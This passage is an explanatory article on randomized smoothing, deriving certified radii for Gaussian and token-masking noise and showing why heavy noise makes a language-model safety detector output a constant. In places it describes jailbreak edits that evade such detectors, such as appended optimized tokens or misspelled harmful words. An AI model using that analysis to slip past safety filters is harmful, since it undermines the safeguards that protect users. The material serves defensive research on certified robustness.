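# The smoothness–utility trade-off in randomized smoothing: why heavy noise makes a detector output a constant

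## How randomized smoothing works and what it guarantees

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier provably resistant to small changes in its input. The operator adds random noise to many copies of each input, runs the classifier on every copy and averages the answers. This average changes only gradually as the input changes, and a theorem limits how fast. The limit guarantees that no change below a certain size, even one chosen by an attacker, can flip the decision. The operator's main choice is how much noise to add. More noise makes the average change more slowly, which strengthens the guarantee but also obscures the differences between inputs that the classifier is meant to detect.

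A guarantee is needed because of adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, give the classic example of a small sticker on a stop sign that makes a self-driving car read it as a yield sign. Similarly, an attacker can get a language model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse by appending a string of optimized tokens (the word fragments the model reads).

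Testing a defense against known attacks cannot rule out a successful attack, which requires a proof. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) attacked three language models with full knowledge of their defenses, using 50 harmful prompts. The models refused at most 2% of the time with the four deterministic defenses, and 62% to 88% of the time with defenses that randomize the input. Chen and colleagues do not take the higher rates as proof of strength, because randomness makes attacks harder to find and the search may have missed one that works.

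### Why checking the network directly does not scale

Formal verification analyzes the network itself to prove that a property holds at every input in a region, for instance that the predicted class stays the same throughout a small ball around one photograph (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). For networks built from ReLU units, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. A ReLU unit passes its input on when the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that once a solver fixes which units are active, the remaining problem is linear and easy to solve, but n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. Reluplex, the solver in that paper, handled networks of 300 units by putting off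 most of the splitting into these cases. Even so, it could need several hours for a single example on a network of that size, according to *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019). Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved under a standard assumption of complexity theory that no exact verifier is fast for all networks, even when random noise is added to every weight.

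Faster verifiers give up exactness and pass an interval of possible values through the network layer by layer. The intervals always contain the true values, but they grow wider than necessary. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example. If x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1, then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each lie between −2 and 2. The sum of these two expressions is 2x₁, which also lies between −2 and 2, but a method that doesn't track how they are related puts it between −4 and 4. Over many layers, this excess width accumulates until the verifier can only return "unknown".

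The field's annual competition gives a fair idea of how large a network verifiers can currently handle. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and vision transformers cut down to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters so that verifiers could handle them. An optional track includes an image network with 138 million parameters. Llama-3-8B, one of the models that Chen and colleagues use as a safety detector, has about eight billion.

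Text is also difficult to verify because the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that a verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, changing just three tokens of a twenty-token prompt gives about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ variants. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), which surveys these methods for language-model safety filters, describes randomized smoothing as scaling to large transformers but requiring the classifier to be retrained on noisy inputs.

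### The parts of a smoothed detector

Take a detector that reads a request x and returns a score f(x) between 0 and 1, close to 1 when the request looks harmful. This ordinary detector is the *base model*, f. A *smoothing kernel*, p(z|x), is the rule that turns x into a random noisy copy z. For text, the kernel might hide each token behind a mask with probability β, the *noise rate*. For an image, it might add to every pixel an independent random number from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, the *noise level*. The *smoothed function*, g, is the average score over the noisy copies:

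g(x) = E[f(z)], with z drawn from p(z|x).

Suppose the operator makes 1,000 copies of a harmful request and randomly masks about a quarter of the tokens in each. The base detector returns 1 on 930 copies and 0 on the other 70, where the masks cover the words that reveal the harm. The smoothed score is about 0.93. The *clean score*, p_A, is the smoothed score of the request before any attack. The operator sets a *threshold*, τ, and reports a request as harmful when its smoothed score is above τ.

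An attacker starts from a harmful request that the detector catches and edits it into x_adv, hoping to push g(x_adv) below τ. The size of the edit depends on the distance used to measure it. For text, the natural choice is the ℓ0 distance, the number of positions changed. For images, it is often the ℓ2 distance, the Euclidean length of the change. The *certified radius* at x is the largest distance within which the operator can prove that the decision stays the same.

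Two numbers describe performance over a test set. *Clean accuracy* is accuracy on unattacked inputs, which for a detector means both catching harmful requests and letting benign ones through. *Certified accuracy at radius r* is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r, so wrong answers don't count even if they are stable.

### Assuming the worst about the base model

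To certify a request, the operator needs a lower limit on g(x_adv) for every x_adv within distance d. The base model may have billions of weights, but the proof uses only one fact about it, its average score p_A on noisy copies of x. Many functions with values between 0 and 1 have that same average, and the certificate uses the one with the lowest average on noisy copies of x_adv. The base model is one of these functions, so its smoothed score at x_adv cannot fall below that minimum.

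Finding the minimum is easier than it sounds. Imagine that the kernel can produce only three noisy copies:

| Noisy copy | Probability from x | Probability from x_adv | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 |

Let p_A be 0.9. The worst-case function has an average score of 0.9 under the first column of probabilities and the lowest possible average under the second. It therefore gives a full score first to copy a, which is common when the input is x and rare when it is x_adv. This adds 0.5 to the clean average and only 0.1 to the attacked one. A full score on copy b brings the averages to 0.8 and 0.4. The last 0.1 has to come from copy c, where a score of 0.5 adds 0.1 to the clean average and 0.3 to the attacked one. The attacked average is therefore at least 0.7, so with a threshold of 0.5 the detector still reports the request. If p_A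 were 0.8, the lowest possible attacked average would be 0.4, and the certificate would fail.

The procedure sorts the noisy copies by the ratio p(z|x_adv)/p(z|x) and assigns score from the lowest ratio upwards until the clean average reaches p_A. Chen and colleagues treat this as a knapsack problem, in which giving score to a copy adds its clean probability to the clean average and its attacked probability to the attacked average. The Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, on the best test for telling two distributions apart, uses the same sorting. The two problems are related because an attacker can move the average only as far as x and x_adv remain distinguishable under the noise. If every ratio in the table were 1, the attacked score would equal the clean score for any base model.

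### The Gaussian certificate

For Gaussian noise the sorting has a simple geometry, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Let the detector screen images now, so that an input is a list of pixel values, and let the attacked image lie at ℓ2 distance d from the original. The ratio for a noisy copy z is

exp( (‖z − x‖² − ‖z − x_adv‖²) / 2σ² ).

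When we expand the two squares, the ‖z‖² terms cancel and the exponent is linear in z. Copies with equal ratios therefore lie on planes perpendicular to the line from x to x_adv. Filling in score from the lowest ratio upwards starts on the side away from x_adv and stops at one of these planes. The worst-case base model scores 1 on the side of the plane where the filling began and 0 on the other side.

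Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse. For the clean average to equal p_A, the plane must stand at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x in the direction of the attack. Seen from x_adv, which lies d further along, the remaining distance is σΦ⁻¹(p_A) − d. The share of attacked copies on the scoring side gives the lower limit:

g(x_adv) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ).

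With the threshold at 1/2, the right-hand side stays above the threshold as long as d is smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Suppose σ is 0.5, on pixel values running from 0 to 1, and the clean score p_A is 0.9. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, the certified radius is 0.64. An attack of size 0.4 can lower the score to 0.68 at worst, so the image still counts as harmful. An attack of size 1.0 could lower it to 0.24. A radius of 0.64 covers a change of about 160 brightness steps out of 255 in a single pixel, or about 16 steps in each of a hundred pixels. With the same noise, a clean score of 0.99 would give a certified radius of 1.16.

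Cohen and colleagues proved that nobody can improve on this radius without knowing more about the base model. Just beyond R, the half-and-half classifier described above is consistent with everything the operator has measured but gives the wrong answer. Real networks rarely match this worst case, so the true safe distance is often larger than the certified one. For more than two classes, they replace the threshold with the probability p_B of the runner-up class and obtain R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). They also point to a later, more general version of this result, in which the smoothed score, measured on the scale Φ⁻¹(g), cannot change faster than 1/σ per unit of distance. Doubling σ therefore halves the steepest slope the smoothed function can have, in every direction, whether or not there is an attacker.

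### Estimating the clean score

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, because it is an average over infinitely many noisy images. The operator instead estimates it by sampling and uses a lower confidence bound. This is valid because a smaller p_A never yields a larger radius, as Chen and colleagues prove for any kernel. In their main experiments, Cohen and colleagues drew 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and a fresh 100,000 to bound its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance per input of certifying too large a radius.

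If 90,000 of 100,000 copies score 1, the bound at that confidence is about 0.897 and the radius in the example shrinks from 0.64 to 0.63. If 90 of 100 copies score 1, the bound drops to about 0.775 and the radius to 0.38. Sampling also caps the radius at about 3.8σ, because even if all 100,000 copies agree, the operator can claim only that p_A is at least 0.99993. Certification is also slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one photograph from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, but only 0.15 seconds to make a plain prediction from 100 copies.

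The theorem applies to the exact average g, which a deployed system estimates from a sample. Cohen and colleagues let their predictor abstain when the sampled vote is too close to determine a winner, and they acknowledge that an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius may be able to make it abstain. A safety filter therefore needs a rule for handling requests on which it abstains.

### From differential privacy to an exact bound

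The first proof of this kind came from the study of privacy. Differential privacy is a standard for adding noise to a computation on a database so that changing one record barely changes the distribution of results. Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. They showed that if a noisy scoring function A meets the standard with parameters ε and δ, its expected score satisfies E[A(x)] ≤ e^ε E[A(x′)] + δ for any x′ within the permitted distance. If the top class's expected score leads by enough, no permitted change to the image can change the prediction. Their system, PixelDP, gave the first certified results on ImageNet. It reached 60% certified accuracy against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.1, while clean accuracy fell by 8.5 percentage points. They also found that a network trained without the noise had almost no certified accuracy.

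Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, replaced the privacy inequality with the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and proved a larger radius for the same noise. Cohen and colleagues then found the exact radius. For the example with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, Lecuyer and colleagues' formula gives a radius of just under 0.20, Li and colleagues' formula gives about 0.52, and the exact formula gives 0.64. These gains come entirely from better proofs, since the classifier and the noise are the same in all three cases. Because the last bound is tight, a larger radius now requires more noise, a higher clean score or further knowledge of the base model.

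Adding noise increases the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) only if p_A, which is an average over noisy copies of the input, doesn't fall too fast as σ grows. If p_A stays at 0.9, doubling σ from 0.5 to 1 doubles the radius from 0.64 to 1.28. If p_A falls to 0.74, the radius stays at 0.64. At 0.6 it shrinks to 0.25, and at 0.5 no certificate remains. Li and colleagues noted in 2018 that a larger σ raises their bound directly but also lowers it by causing more classification errors, so the best choice "is not obvious".

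## Why enough noise makes every input look the same

As σ grows, the clean score p_A falls because the noisy copies of different inputs increasingly overlap. Once a harmful request and a benign one produce nearly the same distribution of noisy copies, no base model can give them very different average scores. A short proof makes this exact, assuming only that the base model's outputs lie between 0 and 1.

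### The largest possible gap between two scores

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the amount of probability we would have to move to turn one into the other. We compute it by adding up p(z|x) − p(z|x′) over every noisy copy z for which p(z|x) is larger. In the earlier example with three noisy copies, only copy a has a higher probability under x than under x_adv (0.5 against 0.1), so the distance is 0.4. The *overlap*, the probability that the two distributions have in common, is the remaining 0.6.

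The gap between two smoothed scores is

g(x) − g(x′) = Σ f(z) [p(z|x) − p(z|x′)],

where the sum runs over all noisy copies (for continuous noise it becomes an integral). A term with a positive bracket adds most when f(z) = 1, and a term with a negative bracket subtracts least when f(z) = 0. The gap therefore cannot exceed the sum of the positive brackets, which is the total variation distance. Both distributions sum to one, so the surplus of x over x′ equals the surplus of x′ over x, and the same limit holds in the other direction:

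|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ TV(x, x′).

The proof holds for any base model, whatever its architecture, size or training. A base model reaches the limit if it scores 1 on the copies more likely to come from x and 0 on the rest. In the three-copy example, a clean score of 0.8 could fall to 0.4, a drop equal to the full total variation distance. A clean score of 0.9 could fall only to 0.7, so a certificate that uses p_A can be stronger than the total variation bound, which has to hold for every p_A. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) expresses the bound that depends on p_A as a growth function, which gives the largest probability a region of noisy inputs can have after the input shifts, given its probability before. The largest increase over all starting probabilities is the total variation distance.

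Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) use the inequality to derive a robustness guarantee in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. Shifting the input lowers the leading class's probability by at most TV and raises a rival's by at most TV, so a class that leads by more than 2·TV stays ahead.

They also prove a converse. If a noise distribution protects every base classifier against a certain shift whenever the lead is larger than δ, then the total variation distance between the noise and its shifted copy is at most δ. If the distance were larger, the probability of some set of noisy inputs would be more than δ higher under the original input than under the shifted one. We could then build a classifier that favors class 1 on that set, and tune it so that class 1 scores exactly 1/2 on the shifted input and more than 1/2 + δ/2 on the original. The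 lead on the original would exceed δ, but the shift would produce a tie, which a tie-breaking rule could settle for the other class. A guarantee that covers all base classifiers therefore requires the noise and its shifted copy to overlap, whatever the shape of the noise.

### The distance for Gaussian noise and for masks

Let two images lie at ℓ2 distance d. Gaussian noise perpendicular to the line between them has the same distribution for both, so only the noise along the line can tell them apart. There, the copies form two bell curves of width σ with centers d apart, and the curves cross at the midpoint. A fraction Φ(d/2σ) of the copies of x fall on x's side of the midpoint, compared with 1 − Φ(d/2σ) of the copies of x′. The difference is the total variation distance:

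TV = 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1.

This agrees with the Gaussian certificate of Cohen and colleagues, under which an attack can lower the score from p_A by at most p_A − Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). That drop is largest at p_A = Φ(d/2σ), where it equals the formula above. When σ is much larger than d, this maximum is close to 0.4·d/σ. Blum and colleagues also derive a bound proportional to d/σ, with looser constants.

| Noise level σ | Largest gap at d = 1 | Largest gap at d = 10 |
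|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

For text, take two requests of equal length that differ in d tokens, and mask every token independently with probability β. If the masks happen to cover all d differing positions, the rest of the text is the same, and the copy is equally likely to come from either request. Copies of this kind have a total probability of β^d. If even one differing position stays visible, it shows a token that only one of the requests contains, so the copy cannot have come from the other. The overlap is therefore exactly β^d, and

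TV = 1 − β^d.

Chen and colleagues prove this split and use it to derive their masking certificate, which guarantees a score of at least p_A − (1 − β^d) after an attack on d tokens.

| Noise rate β | Largest gap at d = 1 | Largest gap at d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

In both tables, noise makes nearby inputs look alike before distant ones. At β = 0.9, the scores of two requests can differ by at most 0.10 if the requests are one word apart, but by up to 0.65 if they are ten words apart.

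Some kernels replace tokens instead of masking them. With uniform replacement, each token stays the same with probability 1 − β and otherwise becomes one of the other tokens in the vocabulary V, all equally likely. For two requests that differ in one token, the total variation distance between their noised distributions is |1 − β − β/(|V| − 1)|. This distance reaches zero at β = 1 − 1/|V|, slightly before β = 1, because at that rate every token is equally likely to appear, whatever the original was. For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, that rate is about 0.99998, so its difference from 1 has no practical importance.

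Once β exceeds 1 − 1/|V|, a noisy copy carries information again because the original token has become less likely than any other. This matters when the vocabulary is tiny. With only two tokens, replacement at β = 1 swaps every token for the other, and anyone can undo the swap. Chen and colleagues give a numerical case with β = 0.9, a clean score of 0.5 and one changed token. The certified lower limit is 0.15 with a vocabulary of three tokens and 0.30 with four. Each limit is the clean score minus the total variation distance, which is 0.35 with three tokens and 0.20 with four. With three tokens and β lowered to 2/3, the distance would be zero and the attacked score would stay at 0.5.

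### A harmful and a benign request one word apart

Chen and colleagues give an example of two requests that differ in a single word. One asks for instructions on how to hack into a corporate network, and the other on how to log into a corporate network. Suppose each word is one token. Let the base detector score a copy 1 when "hack" is visible, 0 when "log" is visible, and some value c when a mask covers the word. The smoothed scores are then

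g(hack) = (1 − β) + βc and g(log) = βc.

The two scores differ by 1 − β for any c. The difference is 0.75 at β = 0.25 and 0.10 at β = 0.9.

Now let an attacker replace "hack" with a misspelling that the base detector takes for a harmless word. This also changes one token, so the attack can lower the score by at most 1 − β. To limit the drop to 0.10, the operator must mask at β = 0.9, and then the requests to hack and to log in also score within 0.10 of each other. The kernel masks every position at the same rate, regardless of what the word there means, so raising β to limit the attacker's influence also limits the detector's ability to distinguish the two requests.

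Changing the threshold τ cannot fix this. To certify the harmful request against every one-word change, the operator needs g(hack) − (1 − β) > τ, which simplifies to βc > τ. Since βc is the score of the benign request, the certificate holds exactly when the detector also flags the request to log in. This is unavoidable because changing "hack" to "log" is one of the one-word changes the certificate covers.

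Noise is more useful when harmful and benign requests differ in more words than the attacker can change. Suppose three words each reveal the harm in a request, and every benign request differs from it in at least those three words. If the base detector scores 1 when any of the three is visible and 0 otherwise, its average score under noise at β = 0.5 is 0.875 for the harmful request and 0 for benign requests. A one-word attack can lower the harmful request's score by at most 0.5, to 0.375. A threshold of 0.2 therefore guarantees detection despite any such attack and causes no false alarms. For a real safety detector, the number of words that reveal the harm limits how large the guarantee can be.

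### What training on noisy copies can recover

Training the base model on noisy inputs can bring the gap closer to the total variation distance but cannot push it higher, because the inequality holds for every base model f. The same limit applies if a denoiser first reconstructs a plausible request, since the denoiser and the detector together are just another base model.

We can also work out what the best base model would output. It receives only the noisy copy z, so the most accurate score it can give is the probability that z came from a harmful request. Let π be the *base rate*, the share of all requests that are harmful. By Bayes' rule,

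P(harmful | z) = π p(z|harmful) / [π p(z|harmful) + (1 − π) p(z|benign)],

where p(z|harmful) is the average of p(z|x) over harmful requests, and p(z|benign) is the corresponding average over benign ones. As noise makes the two averages equal, they cancel and only π remains.

Suppose a service receives only the requests to hack and to log in, and one request in five is harmful. The two requests differ only in the decisive word, so masking any other word makes no difference. When the decisive word is masked, the best score is c = 0.2, the share of requests that are harmful. The smoothed scores are then as follows.

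| Noise rate β | Score of the harmful request | Score of the benign request |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The average score over all requests is 0.20 in every row. Additional noise draws both scores toward the base rate until they meet there.

Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) proved in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* that when a model is trained on noisy copies of its data, there is a critical noise level above which it can no longer fit some labelings of the data that it could fit without noise. Smoothing may therefore make errors unavoidable on a task where a classifier would otherwise make none.

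A small example shows how this can happen. Let the inputs be the numbers −1, 0 and 1, all equally common, and let only 0 be harmful. The strongest evidence of harm is a noisy copy that falls exactly on 0. Even then, the probability of harm is

1 / (1 + 2e^(−1/(2σ²))),

which is 0.79 at σ = 0.5, 0.45 at σ = 1 and 0.34 at σ = 4, approaching the base rate of one third. Suppose the base model must answer yes or no on each copy and makes as few errors as possible. Once σ exceeds about 0.85, this probability is always below one half, and the model never answers "harmful" at all. The majority vote at 0 goes wrong even earlier, at about σ = 0.66. By then, the range of copies that the model labels harmful has become too narrow to contain half of the copies of 0.

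The model fails this early partly because it was trained to label single noisy copies rather than to give accurate results when its outputs are averaged. At σ = 1, a base model that answers "harmful" for every copy between −0.7 and 0.7 makes more errors on single copies, but its smoothed score is 0.52 for the harmful input and 0.34 for the benign ones, so a majority vote classifies all three correctly. At σ = 4, a similar rule with a wider interval still works in principle, but the harmful input scores 0.510 and the benign ones 0.496. A better training objective can therefore delay the failure, but the gap between two inputs' scores cannot exceed the total variation distance between their noise distributions, which for neighboring inputs is 0.38 at σ = 1 and 0.10 at σ = 4.

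Gao and colleagues confirmed in experiments that smoothing needs a model trained on noisy data, and found that such training gave some robustness even without smoothing. They also trained networks on randomly labeled data, which a network can fit only by memorizing. More noise brought training accuracy closer to test accuracy, but considerably lowered accuracy on both ordinary and attacked inputs. Noise therefore reduces both overfitting and accuracy by limiting the labelings the model can fit.

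### Which constant the detector returns

When a mask replaces every token, only the request's length remains, so all requests of the same length get the same smoothed score, which is the base model's output for that row of masks. With uniform replacement at β = 1 − 1/|V|, the constant is the base model's average score on random strings of tokens. Gaussian noise never reaches such an end point because σ can always increase, but the smoothed scores of any two images keep getting closer as it does.

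The value of the constant depends on how the base model handles inputs without usable information:

- A model trained to estimate probabilities returns the base rate of harm in its training data.
- A model trained to give yes-or-no answers with the fewest errors returns the more common class. For most services, this would be "safe".
- A language model prompted to act as a detector follows its instructions. Chen and colleagues tell theirs to classify a request as safe when the content is unclear, which pushes the constant toward 0. An instruction to flag anything unreadable would push it toward 1.
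- A model that has never been trained on noisy inputs may return almost anything.

If the threshold τ is above the common score, the detector passes every request as safe and catches nothing. If τ is below it, the detector flags every request. No edit can change a constant score, so the certificate then covers edits of any size, but the detector is useless because it also blocks every benign request. In the service with two requests, the common score at β = 1 is 0.20. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector is right about the 80% of requests that are benign and certifies no harmful ones. With the same noise and base model but a threshold of 0.1, it is right about only the 20% that are harmful, but it certifies all of them at an unlimited radius.

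Chen and colleagues call a function in this state over-smoothed. They report that when the noise covers the whole prompt, the certified radius of their detector falls toward zero as β approaches 1, even though its threshold is only 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. We would expect this from a base detector that treats unclear text as safe, because the score that all inputs come to share can fall below even a very low threshold.

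### Losses before the constant

No finite amount of Gaussian noise makes the scores exactly equal, and making them nearly equal on all inputs takes a very large amount. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each lies between 0 and 1, two images can be as far apart as √3072 ≈ 55. To guarantee that the scores of any two such images differ by less than 0.10, σ would have to be about 220. Blum and colleagues used σ = 0.12 on images of this size. The accuracy that operators lose at ordinary noise levels therefore has a different cause from scores becoming nearly equal on all inputs.

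Part of the explanation is that the total variation distance describes only one pair of inputs at a time. A distance near 1 means that some base model can tell those two inputs apart, but not that one base model can do so for all pairs at once. In the example with the numbers −1, 0 and 1, the majority vote at 0 fails at σ = 0.66, when the distance between neighboring inputs is still 0.55. It fails because the harmful input has a benign neighbor on each side, and their noisy copies together outnumber its own.

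A detector can still separate two inputs when the gap between their scores is small. At β = 0.9, the best base model gives the requests to hack and to log in scores of 0.28 and 0.18, and a threshold of 0.23 classifies both correctly. About 90 copies are enough to estimate these scores so that two standard errors fit within half the gap, and at β = 0.99 about 1,000 copies are enough. Among 1,000 copies at β = 0.9, the word stays visible in about 100, so an operator who searched the copies for it would find it almost every time. But the guarantee applies only to the average score, so it would not cover a detector that used this search instead.

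One threshold has to work for all requests, and heavy noise can make that impossible. Suppose the service also receives a third request, which is benign but has more suspicious wording. When a mask hides its decisive word, half of the requests that would look the same are harmful. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example masks only the decisive words. At β = 0.25, the benign request scores about 0.13 and the request to hack into the network scores 0.80, so many thresholds separate them. At β = 0.9, the benign request scores 0.45 and the harmful one 0.28. Their order reverses at β ≈ 0.77, and beyond that point any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request also flags the benign one.

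## A safety detector that masks or replaces tokens

Chen and colleagues measured how well noise protects a working safety detector built on chat models from 2023 and 2024. On ordinary harmful requests, raising the noise rate β from 0.1 to 1 shrank the average certified radius from almost two tokens to zero. When they repeated each request five times within the prompt, raising β from 0.1 to 0.25 enlarged the radius from about four tokens to almost seven. The difference comes from the number of words that reveal the harm and the detector's threshold τ.

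### How the detector works

The base detector is a chat model with a system prompt to judge whether the user's request explicitly contains harmful content, instead of answering it, and to reply with one word, "safe" or "unsafe". Chen and colleagues built four such detectors, from Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o. They decided against Llama-3 Guard, a ready-made safety classifier, because it raised more false alarms in their tests.

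Chat models perform poorly on text full of masks or random words, so in the main experiments a diffusion language model repairs each noisy copy before it goes to the detector. Diffusion language models are trained to reconstruct corrupted text. This denoiser and the detector together form the base model f.

The test set is 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of about 500 harmful requests. For each request, the clean score p_A is a 99% lower confidence bound on the probability that the detector calls a noisy copy unsafe, estimated from 1,000,000 copies. Computing all the certificates took about two weeks on eight H800 GPUs. The 99% confidence level applies to each request's radius separately, not to all 50 radii together.

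### The guarantee under masking

Under masking, the noisy copies of two requests that differ in d tokens overlap by β^d. After an attack on d tokens, the smoothed score p_adv therefore satisfies

p_adv ≥ p_A − (1 − β^d).

If p_A is at most 1 − β^d, the certificate guarantees nothing. The detector certainly reports the attacked request when the right-hand side is at least τ, which means

β^d ≥ 1 − p_A + τ.

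We take logarithms and divide by log β. Since log β is negative, the inequality reverses, and the largest whole number d that satisfies it is the certified radius:

R = ⌊log(1 − p_A + τ) / log β⌋.

The quantity 1 − p_A is the detector's *miss rate*, the share of noisy copies of the unattacked request that it calls safe. To certify d tokens, the sum of the miss rate and the threshold τ must not exceed β^d. Chen and colleagues use τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, which allows the following miss rates.

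| Noise rate β | To certify 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.0% | 0.10% | 0.005% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 6.2% | 1.6% | 0.39% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 12% | 6.2% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% |

More noise makes the requirement easier to meet, as long as the miss rate doesn't rise too. A detector with a clean score of 0.95 has a certified radius of 1 at β = 0.1, 2 at β = 0.25 and 4 at β = 0.5.

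The requirement is still stricter than the one for Gaussian noise on images, where a clean score of 0.6 gives a positive radius with a threshold of 1/2. Under masking at β = 0.1, a clean score of 0.90 gives no guarantee, because 1 − p_A + τ is 0.100046, just above β. A clean score of 0.91 gives a radius of 1.

The bound assumes that the base model may return any score between 0 and 1. If the detector only answers yes or no, fewer worst cases are possible, and Chen and colleagues show that a 0–1 knapsack problem, in which each copy scores either 1 or 0, can give a tighter bound. Solving it exactly can take exponential time, so they don't use it in their experiments. They also suggest measuring the base model's score at several reference inputs instead of one. This would rule out more of the pathological worst cases, but sorting by ratio may then no longer solve the problem.

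### Why the threshold has to be so low

Even with a perfect clean score, the attacked score is only guaranteed to be at least β^d. At β = 0.25, two changed tokens lower this bound to 0.0625, far below the 1/2 a majority vote would need. Chen and colleagues therefore set the threshold close to zero, so that the detector reports a request even if only about one copy in 21,700 looks harmful.

They calibrated it on benign prompts from MT-Bench, a benchmark of ordinary questions for chat assistants. For each prompt, they drew 100,000 noisy copies, and wherever the detector called none of them unsafe, they computed a 99% upper confidence bound on the prompt's smoothed score:

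1 − 0.01^(1/100,000) ≈ 4.6 × 10⁻⁵.

If the true score were this high, 100,000 copies would produce no alarm only 1% of the time. The bound holds for each prompt separately. They chose the threshold on the same prompts on which the detector raised no false alarms and did not check it on new ones, so they make no claim about the false-alarm rate on benign requests in general.

False alarms are most likely on benign requests that closely resemble harmful ones. For example, if a request is to log into a corporate network and β = 0.1, a mask covers "log" in a tenth of the copies. If the denoiser replaces that mask with "hack" one time in a thousand, the smoothed score is 0.0001. This is more than twice the threshold, so the detector flags the request. Testing on ordinary chat questions would rarely reveal this problem.

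A low threshold also requires the detector to check many more copies of each input. If an attack pushed the smoothed score down to τ, a sample of 1,000 copies would contain no harmful one about 95% of the time. The filter would need 100,000 copies to reduce that chance to 1%.

The approach works for a detector because a good detector almost never labels a harmless copy harmful. Chen and colleagues also describe a way to certify that a chat model won't begin its reply with "sure", the opening that many attacks try to force. The smoothed score would then have to stay above 1 − 1/|V|, where |V| is the vocabulary size, or about 0.99998 for 50,257 tokens. Masking can guarantee a score of only β^d at most, so certifying even one changed token would require masking practically the whole prompt.

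Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, take a majority vote instead. Their kernel keeps exactly k of the N tokens in the user's message and never masks the system prompt or the chat template. If an attacker changes R tokens, the probability that a copy contains none of them is

P = C(N − R, k) / C(N, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. P has the same role here as β^d. They describe the same trade-off: keeping fewer tokens makes it more likely that a copy excludes the attacker's changes, but lowers p_A. To raise p_A, they fine-tune the base model on masked requests, with the number of visible tokens varying at random.

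The paper's condition for a certificate is p_A − p_B > 1 − 2P, where p_B is the score of the other class. With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A, so the condition simplifies to p_A > 1 − P. This guarantees only that the score under attack stays above zero, which isn't enough to win a majority vote.

A message of four tokens gives a counterexample. Suppose each copy shows one token, and three of the four tokens lead the model to refuse, so p_A is 0.75. For two changed tokens, P is 1/2 and the condition holds. But if an attacker changes two of the three tokens that lead to refusal, the model refuses only a quarter of the copies. For a majority vote, the condition would have to be p_A − p_B > 2(1 − P), which is much harder to satisfy. The printed condition would suit a detector with a threshold near zero.

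### Replacing tokens instead of masking them

Chen and colleagues also certify detectors under uniform replacement, where each wrong token appears with probability α = β/(|V| − 1). Any noisy copy could then have come from either request, so the ratio p(z|x_adv)/p(z|x) is never zero, whereas it is zero for a masked copy that shows a changed token.

With one changed token, there are three kinds of copy:

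| Token at the changed position | Probability from x | Probability from x_adv |
|---|---|---|
| The original token | 1 − β | α |
| The attacker's token | α | 1 − β |
| Any other token | β − α | β − α |

At β = 0.25 and |V| = 50,257, α is about 5 × 10⁻⁶. The worst-case base model first assigns full score to copies that show the original token. This adds 0.75 to the clean average but only α to the attacked one. The rest of the score goes to copies that show neither the original token nor the attacker's, which raises both averages equally. The bound is therefore almost the same as under masking.

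For d changed tokens, Chen and colleagues group the copies by two counts: the number i of changed positions where the copy differs from the original, and the number j where it differs from the attacked request. Every copy in a group has the ratio (α/(1 − β))^(j−i), and the group's total probability under the original request is

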